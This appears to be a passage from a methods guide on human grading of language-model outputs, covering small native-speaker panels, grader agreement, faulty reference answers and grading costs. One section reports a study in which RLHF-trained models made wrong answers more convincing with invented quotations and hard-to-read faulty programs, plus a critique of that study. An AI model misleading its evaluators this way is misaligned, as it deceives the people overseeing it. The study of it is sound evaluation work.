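- who graded which responses, in what order, and whether the graders could see which model had written them;
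- every individual grade from before any discussion, with an anonymous code for each grader that stays the same throughout;
- the name of each agreement measure, its weights, the number of responses behind it, and the full table of one grader's marks against another's;
- the rule for combining grades, and how many responses had no majority or needed a third grader;
- any grades or graders that the researchers removed, and why.

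The individual grades are the most valuable item, because a reader who has them can recalculate nearly everything else. Readers can also use them to catch mistakes in the write-up. For example, Mei and colleagues include a sample paragraph to show how briefly a paper can describe its grading. That paragraph reports their own agreement on yes/no questions as 73%, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section reports 81% and 0.51.

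## What are the limits of a small panel of native speakers?

For many languages, researchers have to use whatever graders they can find. *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (Purason, Kuulmets and Fishel, 2025) describes building and testing models for three languages related to Finnish. Komi has about 160,000 speakers and Võro about 100,000, but only about 30 people can communicate in Livonian. None of them is a native speaker, so fluent speakers did the grading instead.

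A language can also have many speakers and still lack graders. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated a test of AI agents into five languages used in Southeast Asia. The researchers left out Malay, which has tens of millions of speakers, because they had too few native speakers to review the translations. Graders have to write the language well, understand the task and have the time, and researchers have to know how to reach them.

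Ready-made tests are scarce too. When Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, trained a model to follow instructions in Finnish, they translated IFEval with DeepL and checked the responses with a program instead of human graders. A version of the model trained only on English instructions met 31.4% of the requirements in the Finnish test, three points less than a version also trained on all the Finnish data. But a language detector classified only 47% of the first version's responses as Finnish, compared with 96% for the second. A Finnish grader would have noticed this at once, and under most rubrics would have marked the responses in other languages wrong.

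The easiest native speakers to reach are often the researchers and their colleagues. They understand the task and need little training, but they may also have built the models they are grading.

### The 2023 Swedish study

Holmström and Doostmohammadi (2023), in *Making Instruction Finetuning Accessible to Non-English Languages*, tested whether machine-translated instructions could teach a model to follow instructions in Swedish. They translated about 68,000 English examples with DeepL and trained two small models on them: a smaller version of GPT-SW3, the partly Swedish model from the 2024 Linköping study, and OPT, trained mostly on English. They compared these with two larger GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

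The researchers tested the models on 12 tasks from Natural Instructions, which GPT-3 had translated into Swedish. Most of the tasks were about time. For example, a model had to write a question about how long an event lasts, or give a deliberately implausible answer to one. They scored 80 prompts from each task with ROUGE-L and chose five from each for human grading.

Three graders independently scored each response on three criteria: whether it was natural and grammatical, whether it related to the context, and whether it was a correct answer to the task. A 1 meant "not true", a 2 "somewhat true" and a 3 "true".

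| Model | Parameters | Natural | Related | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 175 billion | 2.56 | 2.68 | 2.28 |
| GPT-SW3 | 1.3 billion | 2.39 | 2.38 | 1.84 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 2.45 | 2.38 | 1.76 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1.33 |

The graders most likely scored 60 responses per model, using five prompts from each of 12 tasks, or 240 responses in total. The results section refers to "5 randomly selected generations", which could mean five responses per model, but the averages rule that out. Five responses with three grades each would give 15 grades, and no average of 15 whole numbers rounds to 1.84 (27/15 is 1.80 and 28/15 is 1.87).

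With 60 responses, only the larger differences are reliable. If two models' grades were each spread evenly over 1, 2 and 3, the gap between their averages would have a margin of error of about 0.3. DaVinci's lead of 0.44 over GPT-SW3 in correctness is larger than that, but GPT-SW3's lead of 0.08 over Curie is far smaller. The margins would be wider for a claim about other tasks, since all the prompts came from the same 12 tasks.

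The human grades still showed differences that ROUGE-L missed. Both methods ranked the four models in the same order, but ROUGE-L scored OPT almost level with Curie (0.101 against 0.108), while the graders found OPT clearly worse. The graders also found that OPT's answers were usually wrong, though written in fairly natural Swedish.

Holmström and Doostmohammadi don't report who the graders were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written each response. Their 2024 study with Kuhlmann was stronger in that it used 300 prompts per language and published an agreement figure.

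### Errors in the prompts

Some of the wrong answers in the Swedish study may be due to translation errors. An evaluator rated 120 of the translated test prompts from 1 (significant errors) to 3 (correct and natural). The prompts averaged 2.83 for grammar and naturalness but only 2.55 for accuracy. An average of 2.55 means that 22.5% of the prompts were inaccurate if all the errors were significant, and 45% if all were minor. In a typical set of 60 prompts, about 14 to 27 would have had errors of meaning.

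The researchers also print examples from their other data set, which they used for training and for ROUGE-L. One prompt asked the model to sort words by whether they rhyme. The English word "bat" had been translated as *fladdermus*, which is the right name for the animal but doesn't rhyme with *katt* or *hatt*. In another example, the reference answer gave the median of 3, 7, 1 and 9 as 7, while the model correctly answered 5.

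Faulty prompts probably distort scores more than they distort comparisons between models, because every model gets the same prompts. But they may not affect every model equally, since a model trained mostly on English might infer the intended meaning of a clumsy translation more easily than one trained on good Swedish.

In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of translation. They adapted IFEval to 30 languages and, for five of them, compared a machine-translated version with one they had corrected and localised. They report that the translated prompts understated the models' accuracy by 7% to 22%, though the two versions gave almost the same results in Arabic and Chinese. In Yoruba, models followed every requirement in 22.1% of the localised prompts and 19.8% of the translated ones, a drop of about a tenth.

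A program did the scoring, so graders' habits can't explain this gap. Translation errors may explain only part of it, because the localised prompts also had more familiar subjects. For India, a story about Thanksgiving might become one about Diwali, and one subject may be easier for models than the other.

A native speaker can spot prompts that nobody could follow as written. For example, an instruction to use capital letters makes no sense in Chinese, which has none. If a prompt requires the word "sneaker" ten times, the translator may need to use a particular word for it, and can easily use one word in the requirement and a different one in the rest of the prompt.

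Nguyen and colleagues show how to organise such a check. At least one native speaker per language read between 167 and 254 pieces of translated text and marked each one as fine, as having a minor issue, or as having a major issue that could change the correct action. A language passed if its major issues stayed under a limit the researchers calculated from the sample size. Across the five languages, reviewers found four major issues and 132 minor ones in 1,004 pieces. Recent machine translation is evidently much better than what was available for the Swedish study, at least in languages with plenty of text online. A set of only 60 or 100 prompts does not need sampling, because one native speaker can read them all.

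Researchers have to do this check before the models respond. If graders find a broken prompt later, the researchers should drop it for every model, not only the one whose response exposed the problem.

### Other small panels

In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) trained models mainly on English instructions and tested them in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. They identified 25 kinds of task in a public set of prompts, selected 113 prompts balanced across them, and drew a stratified sample of 30 for human grading. Native or fluent speakers at their laboratory graded the responses from 0 to 2 on six criteria, including helpfulness, fluency and factual accuracy.

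This design prevents any one task from dominating the average, but it leaves little more than one prompt per kind of task. The researchers report that their main model did badly outside English on rhymes and on the rules of sports popular in the United States. These are useful examples of failure, but there are too few prompts to show how often the model fails at either task. Grading on six criteria also takes time. Seven models in four languages produced 840 responses, which required 5,040 grades.

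Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, had a single native speaker grade Basque responses as correct, partially correct or wrong. They drew 100 prompts at random from a public English test set, with a minimum from each category, and translated them by hand. They chose to grade several models on these 100 prompts instead of fewer models on more prompts. One person can apply a consistent standard to all the models, but without a second set of grades, readers can't tell whether anyone else would apply the same standard.

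Purason and colleagues took a more open approach. They chose 80 real requests, 20 each for maths, reasoning, writing and general questions. Speakers translated them by hand and were asked to keep informal features such as missing capital letters. The researchers then surveyed the language communities through social media and personal contacts, asking people to rate how helpful and how natural the responses were on a five-point scale.

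Speakers returned 27 surveys for Komi, 17 for Võro and six for Livonian. The Livonian surveys contained 279 grades for the responses of four models, an average of 0.58 per response, so at least 42% of the responses had no grade. In a related task, when two Võro speakers separately judged whether a human or a machine translation was better, or whether they were equal, they agreed on only 42.5% of items. They would have agreed on about 36% if both had chosen at random in the proportions that the Võro speakers used overall.

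In *InstructLR*, Keita, Diarra and colleagues (2025) show that a small panel can grade a large sample. Two native speakers each of Zarma, Bambara and Fulfulde, three West African languages, compared models' responses to 500 prompts. In Zarma, they preferred the researchers' model to one trained on machine-translated instructions 78.4% of the time, with a 95% interval from 74.6% to 81.8%. That interval is about as wide as 500 independent judgements would give, and it doesn't account for the chance that two other speakers would have had different preferences.

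### What a large panel adds

It is possible to recruit many speakers of some smaller languages. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, opened a website like Chatbot Arena to anyone who spoke Basque. In 14 days, about 1,680 people wrote prompts and gave 12,890 preferences. They judged content and language separately, and if the two judgements conflicted, they also chose which response was better overall.

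Asking about language and content separately showed a difference that a single vote would have hidden. The researchers' best model scored 1083 for language, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1082) and GPT-4o (1093). For content it scored 1127, below Claude's 1150 and GPT-4o's 1183.

The panel was also useful for choosing tests. Average scores on Basque benchmarks ranked the models much as the participants did, with a rank correlation above 0.80. The match was closest for benchmarks written in Basque rather than translated from English. This is a good argument for writing at least some prompts in the language being tested, although researchers then can't compare a model's Basque and English scores on the same prompts.

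Sainz and colleagues used a large panel, but the prizes they offered for activity attracted people who voted carelessly in bulk, whom the researchers had to find and ban. Participants could have any level of Basque, though most reported a high or native level. Their votes show only which model they preferred. A community of 30 speakers couldn't produce a panel this large.

### What can bias a small panel

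Two graders can't represent a language with several dialects, as Keita and colleagues acknowledge about their small panels. Purason and colleagues included text in Seto, a closely related variety, in their Võro training data. A model trained on it might use Seto forms. One Võro grader could mark these as mistakes, while another might accept them. Graders can also disagree about register, for instance when a casual question gets a bookish reply.

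Ideally, a study would have at least two graders from each main dialect, since with only one from each, nobody can tell a dialect difference from a personal one. Few small studies can manage that. It is much easier to write into the rubric that any established dialect is acceptable unless the prompt asks for a particular one. Graders can then flag forms they don't recognise, and a speaker of the other dialect needs to read only those responses. Researchers should also record which variety each grader speaks. Purason and colleagues collected no personal data, which protected people in very small communities but means readers can't check for this problem.

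Graders can miss wrong content when the language is fluent, and they may be especially forgiving when they rarely see a machine write their language well. In Chirkova and Nikoulina's study, the main model's responses outside English averaged 1.81 out of 2 for fluency but only 1.46 for factual accuracy. One fluent but unhelpful Russian response advised the user to install a window blind by following the instructions that came with it. In the Swedish study, a model had to write a question about the order of events, based on a sentence about engines burning petrol. It wrote a question about how petrol is converted into motion and heat. The researchers list this among their positive examples, though the question is arguably about a process and not an order.

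Grading language and content separately helps, as does looking up every factual claim before grading the content. *PARIKSHA* went further by having its LLM judge assess invented content, task quality and the acceptability of the language in separate calls. For human graders, checking facts can take longer than reading the response. Purason and colleagues avoided much of this work by removing prompts that needed expert knowledge to judge, so their results can't show whether a model gives sound medical or legal advice in Komi.

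Bilingual graders may also overlook calques, which are phrases translated word for word from another language. If a model writes that a meeting *tog plats* in Malmö, a Swede who knows English will understand "took place". But the normal Swedish is *ägde rum*, and *ta plats* usually means to take a seat or take up space. A grader who reads English all day may miss this error, which could confuse a reader with little English.

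Monolingual graders would catch more of these calques, but many small languages have hardly any monolingual speakers. Purason and colleagues gave the survey instructions in Estonian or Russian, so all participants presumably read a second language. A practical substitute is to have graders judge the language first, without seeing an English prompt or reference answer, and underline anything they wouldn't say themselves. They would then have to read each response twice. Having an editor or language teacher check a few dozen responses instead takes less work, but gives only a rough estimate of how many calques the panel missed.

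Graders who know which model wrote a response may favour the one they hope will win. Removing the names takes little effort, but a small panel of insiders can sometimes still recognise a model from its responses. In the Swedish study, OPT scored 1.59 for staying on the subject and every other model scored at least 2.38, so a grader could soon have learned to recognise it. Researchers can test for this by asking graders to guess the model for the last 50 responses. With four models, random guesses would be right about 25% of the time. If a grader is right 60% of the time, the blinding has failed, and someone from outside the project should regrade a sample.

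Timing can reveal a model's identity too. Corral and colleagues used the first round of grades to decide which Basque model to train further, so the improved model's responses came later. Its share of correct responses rose from 23% to 30%. Unless the grader marked the older responses again alongside the new ones, the grader's standard may have changed between rounds, and it would have been obvious which model was new. Grading seven borderline responses more leniently would account for the entire gain. There is no sign that this happened, but grading the old and new responses in one mixed set would have ruled it out and required only 100 extra grades.

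Giving annotators the same training raises their agreement, even if the training is wrong. Keita and colleagues trained five volunteers to correct Zarma text and measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.793 on 351 samples. That agreement is high, but the checks focused on grammar and fluency, so it is no evidence that the text was factually accurate.

The best test of whether panel members agree because of the written rubric is to give it to a speaker who has never discussed it with them, and have that person grade about 50 responses. If two panel members agree on 45 of them, but the outsider agrees with each member on only 32, the members are probably following habits that the rubric doesn't mention. Finding another speaker may be the hardest part of the study, and the outsider may be the one who is wrong. The disagreements are still worth reading, because they show which rules need to be written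 down.

Fatigue is a bigger problem when only one or two people can do the grading, and a tired grader may become stricter or less careful. The Basque grader had 600 responses to mark for six models, and each grader in the Swedish study made about 720 judgements.

Shuffling the responses spreads any change in a grader's standard across the models. This adds no grading work and protects the comparison between models, but it doesn't protect the overall score. Short sessions help with both, although the study then takes more days. Researchers can measure the change by mixing 30 early responses in with the new ones near the end. If the grader gives eight of them a lower grade than before and only one a higher grade, the standard has become stricter. In a study of 600 responses, these repeats add 5% to the work.

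### What two or three graders can support

Corral and colleagues' results show which conclusions a very small panel can and can't support. Each row covers the same 100 prompts, which are in Basque in every row but the last.

| Model | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 as released by Meta | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1, trained on translated instructions | 14 | 34 | 52 |
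| The same, with earlier training on Basque text | 23 | 41 | 36 |
| The same, with further training on translated preferences | 30 | 37 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 as released by Meta, tested in English | 91 | 6 | 3 |

The gap between English and Basque is far too large to blame on the grader. Even if every partially correct Basque response had counted as correct, Llama 3.1 would have scored 32 in Basque, compared with 91 in English. The researchers' third model was also clearly better than the original. It gave 23 correct responses against 6, and the margin of error for that difference is about 9 points.

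The benefit of Basque text is less certain. It raised the number of correct responses from 14 to 23, a gain of 9 with a margin of about 11. But it also cut the number of wrong responses from 52 to 36, a drop of 16 that slightly exceeds its margin of 14. The much larger panel in Sainz and colleagues' study later found a strong benefit from Basque text, so the single grader was right about the direction of the effect. The final gain in correct responses, from 23 to 30, is well within its margin of about 12, even before considering the second round of grading.

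Two or three graders can support a claim that one model is much better than another if they all graded both models. They can also show that a kind of failure exists, such as replies in the wrong language or invented words. One clear case is enough to show this, but not to show how common the failure is.

A small panel can't support a precise score, because another pair of graders could easily be several points stricter, and it can't show what speakers of the language in general would think. A cautious report might state that "three Swedish speakers, two of whom wrote this study, marked 60 of 100 responses correct on average", and give each grader's own total. Totals of 58, 60 and 62 would give readers some reason to trust the figure, whereas totals of 45, 60 and 75 would show that the average depends heavily on who happened to be available.

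In one respect, adding a second grader helps more than adding a third, because agreement can't be measured with only one grader. If the second grader has little time, it is better for them to grade 50 responses chosen at random from all the models than every response from one model.

### Pay and credit

The Basque website shows the danger of rewarding quantity. Paying graders per response gives them a similar reason to hurry, even if they are honest. Hourly pay removes that incentive and gives them time to look things up, but the researchers can't be sure of the total cost in advance.

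Some panels are unpaid, such as the five volunteers who graded Zarma for Keita and colleagues. People may be glad to help their language, but a community with a few dozen speakers will get the same request from every new project, and relying on volunteers favours people who can work without pay. Zeng and colleagues state that they paid their translators and annotators fairly and obtained their consent. Readers would learn more from the rate and the number of hours.

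Graders are harder to credit when they come from a small community where people know each other. Purason and colleagues thank their three translators by name and the communities as a group for the grading. Publishing every grade under an anonymous code works well for a panel of strangers, but with six Livonian surveys, a code combined with a home village or an age could identify the person. Researchers should ask graders beforehand whether they want to be named and whether their individual grades may be published.

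Graders who also translate the prompts and help write the rubric have done enough to be co-authors. The report should then say that some of its authors graded the responses. They can still grade without seeing the models' names, and it is better if they had no part in training the models.

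## How often are the graders themselves wrong?

Two graders can agree on every response and still make the same mistakes. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 responses are correct, and both graders accept those 60 along with the same 12 wrong ones. Their agreement is perfect, with a kappa of 1, but they report a strict score of 72 instead of 60. Because agreement statistics only show whether graders apply the same standard, researchers have to check whether the grades are right by comparing them with answers they have better reason to trust.

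In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten students who knew Python judged whether a model's programs were correct, and the researchers ran the same programs through an average of 34 tests per problem. The students' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the full test results. If the students had made their mistakes independently, the first figure would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). They evidently tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they tried similar, simple test cases.

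Adding graders doesn't help when they share the source of a mistake. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that treats every matching judgement as fresh evidence can become almost certain of a wrong label. In one of their tests, language models checked the false claim that *The Hobbit* did not come out on 21 September 1937. Two models read a background note that wrongly gave the date as 22 September, and both accepted the claim. A third model, which hadn't seen the note and looked up the evidence itself, rejected it.

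### Mistakes in the reference answers

A wrong reference answer can lead every grader on a panel to make the same mistake. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems that physicists had contributed along with their solutions. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong, but when the researchers looked more closely and consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Once the physicists had corrected these, the model's answers turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues don't report how many responses they had first marked wrong. They also widened the answer key for two prompts that left a convention open.

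The answers in that study were numbers that nobody could guess, so when a reference solution was faulty, a strong model failed the question and the failure looked suspicious. On a yes/no question, wrong responses also get credit when the reference answer is wrong, and researchers rarely recheck responses that were marked correct.

Audits of other tests have found many more faults. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. They could confirm only 668 as released. They revised another 1,143 and couldn't establish whether the remaining 689 questions and their answers were sound. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong.

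Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by models on six physics tests. The question or the reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, the grading in 95, and the model in only 19. Simple programs made most of the grading errors. One gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

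On four of the six tests, the physicists looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Faulty questions are more common in that group, so these figures don't mean that 94% of all failures on physics tests are false. The cleanest result comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the physics of materials, where the physicists reviewed every question. After they repaired 29 and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, with the same LLM judge grading the responses before and after.

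Faulty grading can also change which model looks best. On one of the six tests, PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5% before the audit. Afterwards they were nearly level, at 90.2% and 89.9%. The questions were chosen based on Sol's failures, and the physicists then removed the faulty ones, which favoured Sol somewhat. But they removed only 13 of 100 questions, so most of the 20-point gap must have come from the grading program.

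Image-recognition tests also contain wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42% to 48% of the errors made by the five most accurate of 103 models fell on images that reviewers or LLM judges had flagged as mislabelled. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) traced some wrong labels in language-model tests to older data sets that later tests had copied without checking. Land used the pattern of results across many models to flag suspicious items, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. One model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, while similar models did so 38% of the time. It may have seen the test's answers in training, in which case the wrong labels raised its score.

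Researchers testing two or three models have too little data for Land's method, but they can still recheck every prompt that all the models failed and every prompt that the strongest model failed but a weaker one got right. They should also tell graders that the reference answer may be wrong and give them a way to flag errors in it. Otherwise a grader who spots a mistake may still feel bound to follow the reference answer.

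### Wrong responses that look right

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes graders miss mistakes. They had models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to respond cautiously in some cases and assertively in others. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 responses, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

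| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Respond cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Respond assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 50 to 60 responses, so the assertive responses may not have had more errors than the others. But the two groups' difference on assertive responses is far too large to be due to chance. The models date from 2023, but there is no obvious reason why readers would have become harder to impress since then.

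Overall impressions also affected the marks. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues marked responses taken from a different prompt as less factual as well as irrelevant, although their facts were no worse. A grader who has already decided that a response is bad may find faults that aren't there, and one who likes it at first will presumably miss some that are.

Wen and colleagues asked whether training can make wrong responses more convincing. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people, or an automatic stand-in for them, approve of. They recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about long texts, and the ten students to judge programs. Each group judged the model's responses to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. The table gives the share of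 wrong responses that people accepted. The two text rows are for models trained with different automatic stand-ins.

| Task | Time limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text, stand-in built for this task | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text, general stand-in | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate, but people approved of their responses 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the text questions, the trained models backed wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the student tried.

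In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the training. The original researchers had cut the texts so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The automatic stand-in was never given the text, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems for the general stand-in and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the study.

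This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, and the increases in the table are probably too large. The criticism matters less for manual grading, because the graders had the full texts. Even before the disputed training, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers.

### Too long or too specialised to check

The time limit explains much of this. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, but the graders had only three. Before the training, they made the wrong decision 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing between the two possible answers. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because they were native English speakers who were used to this kind of reading and earned a bonus for each right decision.

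Specialised responses are hard to check even without a time limit. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. A general panel could only compare such responses with the reference answers, so it would repeat any mistakes in those answers.

Graders who can't check a response in the time they have should mark it "not checked" instead of guessing. Researchers can then pass it to someone with more time or knowledge, and report how many responses nobody checked. If 15 of 100 responses stay unchecked, the true score could be up to 15 points higher than a score that counts them all as wrong. Without this option, graders will probably give most of these responses the grade that fits their first impression.

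### What grading errors do to the score

Graders sometimes miss a fault and mark a partially correct response as correct. They can also mark a correct response as wrong because they don't recognise a valid answer, as when someone who has never heard of Sala rejects it from a list of Swedish cities. Together, these errors can raise the strict score while lowering the lenient one. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 responses are correct, 30 are partially correct and 20 are wrong. If graders miss the fault in 10 of the partially correct responses and reject 3 of the correct ones, they report 57, 20 and 23. The strict score rises from 50 to 57, while the lenient score falls from 80 to 77.

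The effect is easier to calculate with only two grades. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 responses are truly correct, and graders pass 95% of the correct responses and 30% of the rest. They pass 76 correct responses and 6 others, so the observed score is 82, close to the true 80. For a weaker model with 40 truly correct responses, they pass 38 correct ones and 18 others, so the observed score is 56. The real gap between the models is 40 points, but the measured gap is only 26. In general, the measured gap is the real gap multiplied by the difference between the two pass rates, here 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, and grading more responses doesn't change this.

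Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction of the error depends on how good the model is. Their work is about LLM judges, but the arithmetic is the same for people. The observed score is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones, and it is accurate when the true score equals

false pass rate / (false pass rate + false rejection rate)

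In the example, this is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. A model with a true score of 98% would get only about 93.7%. Most of its recorded failures would be false, because out of every 100 responses, graders would reject 4.9 correct ones and only 1.4 wrong ones. For the model with a true score of 40%, fewer than 5% of rejections would be false. As models improve, grading errors will make up a growing share of the failures a panel records, which helps explain why recent audits of strong models have found so few real mistakes.

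All this assumes that graders judge every model equally well, which may not be true if one model writes more persuasively. Suppose model A gets 70 responses out of 100 right and model B gets 65, and graders pass 95% of the correct responses from both. If they pass 30% of A's wrong responses but 50% of B's, A scores 75.5 and B scores 79.3, so the worse model gets the higher score.

### Checking and correcting the grades

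Rechecking doubtful grades can correct mistakes, but the choice of which grades to recheck can introduce a new error. If an expert rechecks only the stronger model's 18 rejected responses and restores the 4 correct ones, the model's score rises from 82 to 86, further from the true score of 80. Researchers and developers tend to question failures, and the physics audits also mostly started from failures. A fair recheck also covers a random sample of accepted responses.

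Rechecking the responses that graders disagree on avoids this problem and saves work. The table uses the same error rates as before and assumes that graders make mistakes independently and that the expert is always right.

| Method | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| One grader | 82 | 56 | 26 |
| Majority of three graders | 83.7 | 52.7 | 31 |
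| Two graders, expert settles disagreements | 81.6 | 45.3 | 36 |

The expert would need to read only about 16 of the stronger model's responses and 29 of the weaker one's. But if the graders always made the same mistakes, they would never disagree, and both methods would leave the gap at 26 points. The students' shared mistakes in the programming study suggest that the real benefit is somewhere in between, so it helps to have the expert also read a few responses on which the graders agreed, as Kanaan and colleagues did.

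Experts find more errors than crowdworkers, but they can't resolve every case. The researchers in Hosking's study reported about 11 times as many factual errors in assertive responses as the crowdworkers did, although they may also have spent longer on each response. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams repair faulty questions separately before other experts made the final decision, and more than a quarter of the exam was still unsettled.

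There is little evidence on whether extra time makes graders more accurate. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and still made more mistakes, but an 18-second difference is too small to show whether time matters. Neither group worked with different time limits. More time very likely helps when the difficulty is how much there is to read, since the right answers to the text questions came from people who had read without a time limit. It may do little for a grader who doesn't know what to look for.

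Researchers can measure graders' error rates directly by planting items whose grades they already know, as long as those items are as hard as the real ones. Hosking and colleagues planted responses to the wrong prompt, and crowdworkers rated them lower than the genuine response over 97% of the time. The crowdworkers also agreed fairly well on factual errors, at 0.64 on a measure similar to kappa. But in the follow-up experiment, which had much the same set-up, crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors. The planted items showed that people were paying attention, but not that they could spot a false claim. Better items are real responses from the pilot that an expert has checked slowly, including fluent ones with a single hidden fault.

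Reference answers also make good planted items, because they test the rubric as well as the graders. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) applied its own rubrics to the papers and reports its tasks were based on. Most scored 100%, but one original paper scored only 50%. A result like this means that the rubric requires something a good answer doesn't need or that the reference answer is incomplete, and it is useful to find this out before the main grading starts.

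Researchers can also use planted items to correct a score:

corrected score = (observed score − false pass rate) / (pass rate for correct responses − false pass rate)

The formula gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.80 for the stronger model and 0.40 for the weaker one. It dates from 1978 and comes from work on medical tests. If the error rates come from 50 correct and 50 wrong planted items, the correction widens the stronger model's margin of error from about 7.5 points to 14, and the weaker one's from about 10 to 19. A small study may therefore do better to report the uncorrected score next to the error rates.

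The correction can also do harm when error rates differ between models. If researchers apply A's rates to both A and B in the example above, A's corrected score is 70 and B's is nearly 76, so B's false lead grows from about 4 points to 6. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case with LLM judges. On biology questions, the same judge's two pass rates differed by 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Correcting both models with shared rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Planted items should therefore include responses from every model, and researchers should calculate each model's rates separately before combining them.

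A language model can help find mistakes that people miss. In *TheoPhysEval*, disagreement between a strong model and the answer key exposed the faulty solutions. But a model's agreement doesn't prove that a grade is right. The LLM judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found. A judge may also share a bias with the graders, such as one toward long or confident responses, in which case its agreement adds little evidence that the grade is right.

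A model is most useful for pointing to specific claims that a person can look up. Graders should give their own grade before they see the model's comments. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had first checked a response for a list of errors gave overall ratings that followed the list more closely, so a model's list of faults would probably influence graders too. Keeping both the first and the revised grade shows how often graders changed their grades after seeing the comments, and an expert can check a sample of those changes to see whether they were improvements.

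## What does manual grading cost, and how can the budget be stretched?

A manual grading study mostly pays for people's time, so a budget starts with the number of grades and the minutes each one takes:

hours = prompts × systems × grades per response × minutes per grade / 60 + preparation + training + checking

The Remote Labor Index is expensive to grade. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders had up to 20 minutes for each piece of work and took 11.4 on average. With three graders for each of the 230 projects in the private test set, that comes to about 131 hours for one AI agent and 787 for six. A side-by-side comparison took 17.4 minutes, so comparing one pair of agents on every project takes 200 hours, and comparing all 15 pairs would take about 3,000. The researchers also paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for 550 past projects, or about $22,500 in total, and fewer than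 half of those projects reached the final test.

Grading ordinary instructions is quicker. Suppose two graders each mark three systems' responses to 300 prompts, spending two minutes per response, and a third person settles the quarter of cases where they disagree.

| Work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Listing what each prompt demands | 300 prompts × 2 people × 1 minute | 10 |
| Training | 2 graders × 4 hours | 8 |
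| Pilot | 2 rounds × 30 responses × 2 graders × 2 minutes | 4 |
| Grading | 300 prompts × 3 systems × 2 graders × 2 minutes | 60 |
| Settling disagreements | 225 responses × 2 minutes | 7.5 |
| Total | | 89.5 |

At $25 an hour this costs about $2,240, and a third of the time goes on work other than the main grading.

Collecting fewer second grades saves time with the least loss of precision. If both graders mark the same 60 prompts and split the other 240 between them at random, the total falls to 59.5 hours. With the standard deviations used earlier (5 points for leniency, 40 for items and 25 for the rest), the standard error of each system's score rises only from 4.3 to 4.4 points.

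Graders can also mark all three responses to a prompt in a row. If a grader spends one of the two minutes per response reading the prompt and the reference answer, marking three in a row takes four minutes instead of six. However, graders may start comparing the responses with each other instead of applying the rubric.

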